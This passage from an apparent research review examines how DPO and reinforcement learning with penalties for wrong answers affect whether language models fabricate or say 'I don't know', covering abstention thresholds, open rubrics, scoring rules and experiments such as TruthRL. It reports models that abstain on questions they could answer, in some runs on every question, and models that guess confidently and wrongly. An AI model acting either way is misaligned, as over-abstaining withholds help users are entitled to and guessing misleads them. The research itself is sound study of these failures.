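The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49 if the rejected answer becomes 100 times less probable and the preferred one doesn't change. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer becomes 10 times less probable and the rejected one 1,000 times less. In practice, both probabilities often fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for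 both to approach zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both also fall on test data.

The probability that the paired answers lose goes to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on single prompts. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

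This can't happen in the birthday example, where every answer has its own logit, but a real model computes all its logits from a shared internal state. Suppose that state is a single number, and a word's logit is the state multiplied by the word's position on a scale, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training increases the state to widen the gap between "No" and "Never". Each unit of increase lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.5 and the logit of "No" by 1, and raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

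Razin and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74% to 33%. Training on pairs where both answers are abstentions might similarly teach a model to answer when it should abstain, though Razin and colleagues did not test this.

One remedy is to add the ordinary next-word loss on the preferred answer:

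L_total = L − (α / |y_w|) · ln π(y_w | x)

where |y_w| is the answer's length in tokens and α the weight of the extra term. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the term kept the preferred answers from becoming less probable. Llama 2 70B then solved 73.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 61.8% after plain DPO. Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions alone reached 65.2% and made the rejected solutions more probable too, so the penalty on wrong answers also mattered. The term is still in use: *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that it beat plain DPO on a different task.

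The added term's drawback for factuality is that it raises the probability of everything in the preferred answer, including any false sentences. Pang and colleagues largely avoided this by checking final answers against a key, but a biography may be preferred only because it is less inaccurate than the alternative. A developer could apply the term only to the sentences that a mask keeps.

Another remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over each answer, which gives a vector h_w for the preferred answer and h_l for the rejected one. They then score each pair by

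h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

Training on pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred answer's probability more. In the refusal experiment, adding the next-word loss prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further.

This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that similar summaries make better pairs. However, Ye and colleagues measured how many words the summaries shared, while Razin and colleagues compared internal states and found that word-level similarity did not predict the loss of probability. The unadjusted score also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, as it often is in factuality pairs.

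### Truer answers are often shorter

Removing false claims from an answer shortens it, so the preferred answer in a factuality pair tends to be the shorter one. Length is an easy difference to learn, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to write less instead of learning which claims to leave out.

At Meta, Chen and colleagues countered this by matching lengths. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and chose the pair with the largest gap in factual precision, requiring a gap of more than 10 percentage points and a preferred answer whose length was within 10% of the rejected one's. They dropped prompts without such a pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

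| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After length-matched DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

The level of detail recovered and precision kept rising, so the model did not simply learn to write shorter answers. How much the length-matching rule contributed is unclear, because the table has no run without it. GPT-4o, the judge, also rated the answers much lower. The rule keeps the two answers in a pair about equally long, but it does not ensure that either one addresses the question.

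Ye and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off. ChatGPT preferred the summaries that the models produced before DPO in seven of eight comparisons, apparently because they contained more detail. After DPO, the summaries were more abstract and left out some details, which lowered the risk of errors.

Preferred answers can be shorter or longer than rejected ones. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) ranked answers by how consistent their claims were across samples. The preferred answers were generally shorter for Phi-3 but longer for Llama 3. Choosing some of the rejected answers by length, to strengthen either pattern, lowered factual precision. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) corrects for length differently, by adding a length term to the loss. This term was designed for answers that grow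 too long because judges favour length, rather than for answers that become too short.

### Why fixed pairs go stale

Developers usually collect DPO pairs once, before training begins. Suppose the starting model often writes, falsely, that a physicist won a Nobel Prize, and several pairs penalise this. The model may stop making the claim and instead credit her with another award that appears in none of the stored answers. No pair penalises the new error, and further passes over the old pairs mostly penalise a claim the model no longer makes. The training loss can still keep falling. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

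Pairs can also be a poor match for the model being trained from the start if another model wrote them. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama on answers sampled from InternLM2 7B, 59% of its sentences were true, compared with 78% when it trained on its own answers. When Llama wrote the preferred answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, the figure after training was 39%, below the 49% before training, even though the preferred answers should have been more accurate. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that describe images, whose most common hallucinations remained common after training on other models' answers.

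A stronger model's answers can still help a weaker one. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved a base version of Mistral more than Mistral's own pairs did. Other models' pairs worked less well for models that were already instruction-tuned, such as Llama 3 8B. These tests measured general answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about fabrication.

The clearest test of training on new pairs from the updated model comes from mathematics. Pang and colleagues' model solved 73.1% of the problems after one round of training. Doubling the number of pairs from the starting model raised this to 74.8%, while a second round with new pairs from the updated model raised it to 78.0%. Two more rounds brought it to 81.6%, with smaller gains each time. Online reinforcement learning goes further by sampling new answers throughout training, so it can penalise new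 errors soon after they appear if the verifier is fast enough to score every new answer.

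## How large must the penalty be before saying "I don't know" pays?

A developer with a fast verifier still has to choose how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. In the three-way reward, a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If λ is too small, a model still scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, but if λ is large, even a model that is usually right scores higher by abstaining.

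### The answering threshold

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · λ

Answering beats the 0 for abstaining when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, t. The rule is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow.

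| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A very small penalty is enough to stop blind guessing when there are many possible answers. With k equally likely answers, a guess scores worse on average than abstaining once λ exceeds 1/(k − 1), which is 1/364 for a birthday and 1/3 for a four-option question. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining can't beat it unless λ is above 1. High confidence thresholds need large penalties, and a developer who wants answers only above 99% confidence has to set λ to 99.

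Credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. Adding λ to all three scores and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error, so the expected score for answering is p − t.

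All three versions rank models identically at any one threshold, but the gaps between models differ in size. At λ = 9, a lead of 0.10 on the penalty scale is a lead of 0.01 on the credit scale, so an average over several thresholds depends on which scale the evaluator picked. The three are interchangeable as training rewards in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

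Verifier errors shift the threshold. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share e of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, answering beats abstaining only when p(1 − e) > t. With e at 5%, the threshold rises from 75% to 79% at λ = 3 and from 90% to 95% at λ = 9. If e is above 10%, a model should abstain at λ = 9 even when it is certain.

### Two models whose ranking depends on λ

A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models in OpenAI's SimpleQA results. OpenAI reports 24 right and 75 wrong answers per 100 questions for o4-mini, and 22 right and 26 wrong for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The table gives the total scores.

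| Penalty λ | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model gives two more correct answers than the newer one but 49 more wrong ones, so the ranking reverses once the penalty for an error exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04 of a point. At that penalty, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above about 4%.

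A program that replies "I don't know" to every question outscores both models when λ is 1 or more. A model's total is above zero only if the share of its attempts that are correct exceeds the threshold, and that share is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. These totals apply the penalty after the fact, though, and the models might have abstained more if they had been given the penalty in advance.

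### Stating the cost in the question

Evaluators have usually applied error penalties when scoring without telling the model about them. In their 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that abstaining earns 75% credit, or that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess. Students also know the scoring rule when they sit an exam. Older SAT papers penalised wrong answers, according to United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts*.

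The proposal targets mainstream benchmarks because most of them reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. Its graders score replies to real user chats out of 10. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 because it doesn't solve the user's problem, while a fair reply containing fabrications gets 5 or 6. The researchers propose adding open rubrics to existing tests such as SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, instead of creating more hallucination tests that few leaderboards include.

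They also reran the comparison of the two OpenAI models. With no rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining, not from knowing less. It also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it attempted another 61.7% of the questions but got only another 5.8% of the total right. About 9% of the extra guesses were correct, so they would lose points overall once the penalty λ exceeded about 0.1.

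The main case study used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four frontier models, queried in February 2026. It tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The prompts stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows average scores for penalties of 0 and 1, without and then with the agreement check.

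| Model | λ = 0, not stated | λ = 0, stated | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score in the first column, which is ordinary accuracy, so a developer who selects methods by accuracy would reject it. The check raises every score in the other three columns, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage its adoption.

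Part of that result comes from the design. An agreement check that abstains makes no sense when the prompt forbids abstaining, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains in the second column therefore come from a different method. At λ = 1, the check helps whether or not the prompt states the penalty, so it would already be worth using under a hidden penalty.

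Even without any check, telling Grok 4 the penalty raised its score at λ = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the penalty also lets a cautious model compete on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty. Abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being correct and followed the rule would not average below zero over thousands of questions, because every answer it gave would have a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence, but the same scores could also come from models that estimated their chances fairly well and didn't apply the stated threshold.

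### Do models respond to the stated cost?

In all but one case, the four frontier models abstained somewhat more when the stated threshold rose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt, and puts the penalty into the training reward instead.

Small open models hardly respond to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. All 12 scored below zero at a threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at that threshold from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should increase abstention, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with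 this line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% rate might have wrongly concluded that the models were following the rule.

To test whether models could apply the rule when given the odds, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models also weighed their own opinion of the answer against the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate a failure to apply the rule. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rate on ordinary questions still changed by only about 3 points as the threshold rose.

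### Asking for a confidence number

An evaluator can avoid choosing λ by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. The evaluator then needs a scoring rule that gives the model its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually assigns. Such a rule is called proper, and it is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

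p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the minimum is at q = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

The Brier score is closely related to the three-way reward. As Moon notes, proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores at single thresholds. On the scale that Terven and colleagues use, an answer earns y − t. Suppose that the model answers whenever q exceeds t, and average its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

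∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2 = ½ · [y − (q − y)²]

The result is half the difference between correctness and the Brier score. A model that scores well on this measure does well on average across all values of λ, and each user can apply their own threshold to the confidence it reports.

The y in that formula matters because, on the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect 0 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. With y included, an honest model's expected score is p² per question (before halving), so it scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

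Terven and colleagues warn that a better Brier score does not by itself mean better calibration. For example, two models that are each right half the time can both be perfectly calibrated but score differently. If one always reports 50% confidence, it scores 0.25. If the other reports 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong, it gets a better score of 0, because its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

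Kalai and colleagues see a practical reason to prefer abstention in many applications. Some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding a doubtful answer is safer for them than giving it with a confidence score.

### Objections

No single penalty λ suits every use. An evaluation score that Anthropic used in 2026 gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, points out that the same error can do more harm in some settings than in others. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but not when a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment.

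The open rubric is a good answer to this for benchmarks. As OpenAI's preprint argues, whatever threshold is stated, a model does best by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below it. Santosh Vempala, one of the preprint's co-authors, calls this behavioural calibration in a talk about the preprint. The open rubric is a weaker answer for everyday use because, as Kalai and colleagues accept, users rarely state a threshold. Someone then has to choose a default, or the model has to infer the stakes from the conversation, and the case study tests neither approach.

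A second difficulty is that a model must estimate its chance of being right before it can apply the rule. In *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the preprint in The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero argues that hallucinations won't fall meaningfully until models can handle inputs unlike their training data. His example is the riddle in which the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the riddle is changed so that the mother died in the accident, the surgeon is the father, but models still answer the familiar version, and a model that doesn't notice the change has no reason to abstain.

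OpenAI replies that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when someone asks it a question in Māori. This argument is convincing where ignorance is obvious, but ignorance isn't obvious in the surgeon riddle.

Jiang studied a formal version of Romero's worry, in which a learner must work out from labelled examples both what to answer and when to abstain. If the task is to find one cut-off point on a line, the learner can abstain in the gap between the nearest examples on either side, which removes most of the extra loss from a heavy penalty. If the task is to find an interval, a short one could lie undetected in any gap between examples. In that case, given enough examples, abstaining reduces the loss by only a constant factor, however large the penalty.

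A separate confidence check has given mixed results. For each question, Moon asked the model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert its reply into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. With labels from the test questions and a threshold of 50%, the check released 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, the score was negative at a threshold of 75%.

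Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge answers from Qwen3-14B. With the selector, the model answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% with a simpler confidence filter, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, using the selector did worse than always abstaining. So models have usable information about whether their answers are right, but a threshold tuned on one set of questions can fail on another.

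Estimating confidence also takes computing time. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, makes this objection in an article republished by Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, and also predicts that users would dislike the extra abstentions. He argues that cheaper chips won't close the cost gap between estimating confidence and guessing, because they make guessing cheaper too. The agreement check in the case study supports his objection, since it needs two answers and a judgement for every question. Moon's check needs less computing, adding one query per answer. A model that learned in training when to abstain might need no extra step.

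Benchmark scoring may not be the main cause of the problem. OpenAI wrote in its own announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but the case study doesn't test it. The study shows that a different score would favour one method of reducing hallucinations, but not that developers would then adopt that method. Romero doubts that companies would welcome tests that draw attention to their products' flaws, although Anthropic's use of a penalised score is a small counterexample.

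The evidence against the rewards used in training is more direct. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports experiments in which models largely stopped saying "I don't know" to unanswerable problems after training with a reward that only correct answers could earn. Developers can change that reward without waiting for any leaderboard to change.

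## Do models fabricate less when reinforcement learning uses such a penalty?

Reinforcement learning with a three-way reward makes small open models give fewer false answers. Wei and colleagues at Meta and the University of Virginia tested this in detail with TruthRL, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Averaged over four question sets, TruthRL cut wrong answers by at least 60% in both of its main models. Wrong answers can fall because a model gets more questions right or because it declines to answer more often, and the balance between the two varies considerably across experiments.

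### How GRPO scores an abstention

The weight that GRPO gives to each sampled answer is called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. A two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so both answers get −1. Both rewards equal the mean, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward with λ = 1 gives 0 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

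The three-way reward can also discourage abstaining. If a group of eight has four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean reward is 0.25 and each abstention gets an advantage of −0.30. With two right and four wrong, each abstention gets +0.30. Training therefore favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% answering threshold for λ = 1. This signal also changes as the model learns, unlike the fixed labels in relabelled fine-tuning data.

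### What TruthRL changed

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each. They tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training: Natural Questions, where each answer is a single fact, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where answering requires combining several facts. They used a language model as the verifier. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and got none right.

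On CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt, the three-way reward reduced Llama's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and abstentions from 7.7% to 24.0%, so the increase in abstentions accounts for about two thirds of the fall. The two-way reward produced more right answers, 60.3%, but 39.5% were wrong and the model almost never abstained. The three-way model scores higher overall if the deduction for a wrong answer is more than about 0.18 of the credit for a right one.

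The table gives averages over all four question sets, as right / wrong / abstained per 100 questions.

| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
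| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

Only Llama with documents gave more right answers after training than before. The gain seems to come from rewarding correctness, not from scoring abstentions above errors, because the two-way reward raised right answers further. This makes sense if training mainly teaches the model to find facts in the documents. Without documents, the two-way reward also added some right answers, but it added more wrong ones, as expected from a model that now guesses at everything.

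The balance between right answers and abstentions can vary greatly with the type of question. On CRAG questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", Llama's wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while right answers rose by 19 points and abstentions by only 4. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the two-way model was wrong on nearly all of them.

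TruthRL loses fewer right answers than the relabelling method that Wei and colleagues used as a baseline. For Qwen without documents, TruthRL gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than relabelling and only about 2 more wrong ones. It also did better than DPO. For Llama with documents, three rounds of DPO with fresh pairs gave almost the same share of right answers as TruthRL, 44.3%, but 31.7% wrong answers, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. A fourth round of DPO raised wrong answers to 42.8%.

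Larger models improved less. Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% on average, while its right answers stayed at about 51%, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining more often. The choice of grader made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's CRAG results. Its wrong answers stayed between 18% and 20% when three different language models graded them.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

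TruthRL's λ of 1 was a choice, and Wei and colleagues tested it by training Llama with three different rewards for abstaining. With a reward of a for abstaining, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the answering threshold is (1 + a)/2. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
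| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of zero trains for. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, to match the 75% confidence threshold, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 per 100 questions and the one trained with zero scores −1.6. Zero still looks like a sensible default, because the model trained with it scores higher than the one trained with −0.5 even when a wrong answer loses only a third of a point.

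The best setting also depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The table again shows right / wrong / abstained per 100 questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
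| −0.5 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The threshold rule predicts something like Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention. Granite is right a little under half the time. If it can't tell easy questions from hard ones, it should answer nearly everything at a threshold of 37.5%, which a reward of −0.25 implies, and almost nothing at 50%, which a reward of zero implies. It had some ability to tell them apart, since 15 of the 21 answers it still gave with a reward of zero were right.

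Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but their Qwen results only weakly support this. Wrong answers fell clearly only at a reward of +0.3, where the model gave about 17 fewer wrong answers but also about 17 fewer right ones. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The test set had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

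On open-ended mathematics, the same method had the opposite result. With an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite's right answers rose from 46% to 66%, and it never abstained. Before training it had said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of problems, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, using data in which a random 30% of answers were "I don't know", and set the abstention reward to −0.5. This gave 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% abstained. They describe it as halving the untrained model's errors while lowering accuracy by about 10 points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, right answers fell by 31 points and wrong answers by 8.

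*Honesty over Accuracy* reports a better trade-off on a larger test set of 2,538 harder mathematics problems. Its team trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, avoiding five errors for each right answer it lost. With λ = 10, it got only 2.75% wrong, but it abstained on 34% and got only about 63% right. It lost roughly three right answers for each error avoided, which is still worthwhile if an error is penalised ten points.

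In these experiments, models sometimes abstained on problems they could solve. The same team tested a model trained with λ = 1 on logic puzzles and asked again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, though wrong answers also rose.

### Stating the risk level in the prompt

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model that could handle every penalty. For each training problem, they drew a random risk level t between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t).

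Multiplying these rewards by 2(1 − t) and then adding 2t − 1 gives an equivalent set that is easier to read: +1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is 2p − 1. This exceeds the reward for abstaining exactly when p > t, so the risk level in the prompt is the threshold for answering.

After GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B abstained about as often at every threshold t, and abstained too much even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from mixing so many thresholds. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports only slightly more success with one model and five stated penalties. That model's abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

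*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance, which also employed most of Wu's team, attributes the problem more specifically to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t. At t = 0.9, an abstention earns 0.9 more than a wrong answer, while a right answer earns only 0.1 more than an abstention. These unequal gaps should make the model cautious. But in a group of two responses with different rewards, GRPO turns either gap into advantages of +1 and −1, and it does the same at t = 0.1. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't affect the advantages in any group with only two distinct rewards. Groups with all three outcomes preserve some of its effect, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

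*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. When a model seldom answers, GRPO acts as though the penalty were 1, whatever value the developer chose. This doesn't affect TruthRL, because its penalty is already 1. The signal doesn't always vanish, since the models that Jha and colleagues trained did respond to different rewards. Those models may have produced enough groups with all three outcomes.

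He and colleagues subtract the group mean but no longer divide by the standard deviation. With that change alone, examples at t = 0.9 dominate training because their original penalty reaches 9. To correct this, they multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and raise b steadily from 0 to 1. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0, and the model failed to distinguish the risk levels when b was fixed at 1.

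With the full method, a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did adjust its behaviour to the value of t in the prompt. Across eight benchmarks, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%. The share of attempted answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% specified in the prompt. When He and colleagues retrained the methods of TruthRL and of Wu's team for comparison, the results of both barely changed with t. The new method reduced ability only slightly. With t set to 0, the model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

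### New kinds of question

TruthRL's training on CRAG also reduced wrong answers to other factual questions, but by uneven amounts. When Llama answered without documents, wrong answers fell by 63% on CRAG, 65% on HotpotQA and 75% on MuSiQue, but only 37% on Natural Questions. Right answers hardly changed on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and fell from 10.5% to 8.2% on MuSiQue, so the model made fewer errors on these other datasets almost entirely because it abstained more often.

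GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, helps test whether the TruthRL model had simply learned to refuse unfamiliar tasks. The model got 84.6% of the problems right, up from 83.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. The relabelled model abstained on 91% of the same problems.

A model should decline some questions however much it knows, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary context. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, retrained Llama and Qwen3-8B with TruthRL's reward on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which collects such cases. After this training, Llama declined 76% of the questions it should have declined in a set about outdated information, compared with 66% after relabelling. On questions with false premises it declined only 47%, about the same as with the other training methods. For Qwen, relabelling did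 roughly as well as reinforcement learning on both sets. Pan and colleagues don't report results for the untrained models, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to report its confidence in each answer, with a reward equal to correctness minus the Brier score. They trained it only on mathematics, then gave it a harder test, the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, where it knew about 6% of the answers. The chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. If it had abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would have given at most 46 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with at least 79 before training. Training on mathematics therefore helped on another subject, but a user would still see far more false answers than true ones.

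He and colleagues trained on both mathematics and HotpotQA, but their method still gave little control over accuracy on a revised version of SimpleQA. Their 30-billion-parameter model lost fewer points than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning because it abstained more. But the accuracy of the answers it gave, averaged over the risk levels, was 37 percentage points below the target, almost exactly the same shortfall as with ordinary training. The same method met its targets on competition mathematics.

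## Why do some penalised models stop answering, and how can this be avoided?

A three-way reward should make a model abstain only on questions it would probably get wrong, but in some training runs the model came to abstain on all the others too. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward, which is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. At the smallest of the three batch sizes tested, the model soon abstained on every question. Training then had no further effect, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses to the same question, and all eight responses were abstentions that earned 0.

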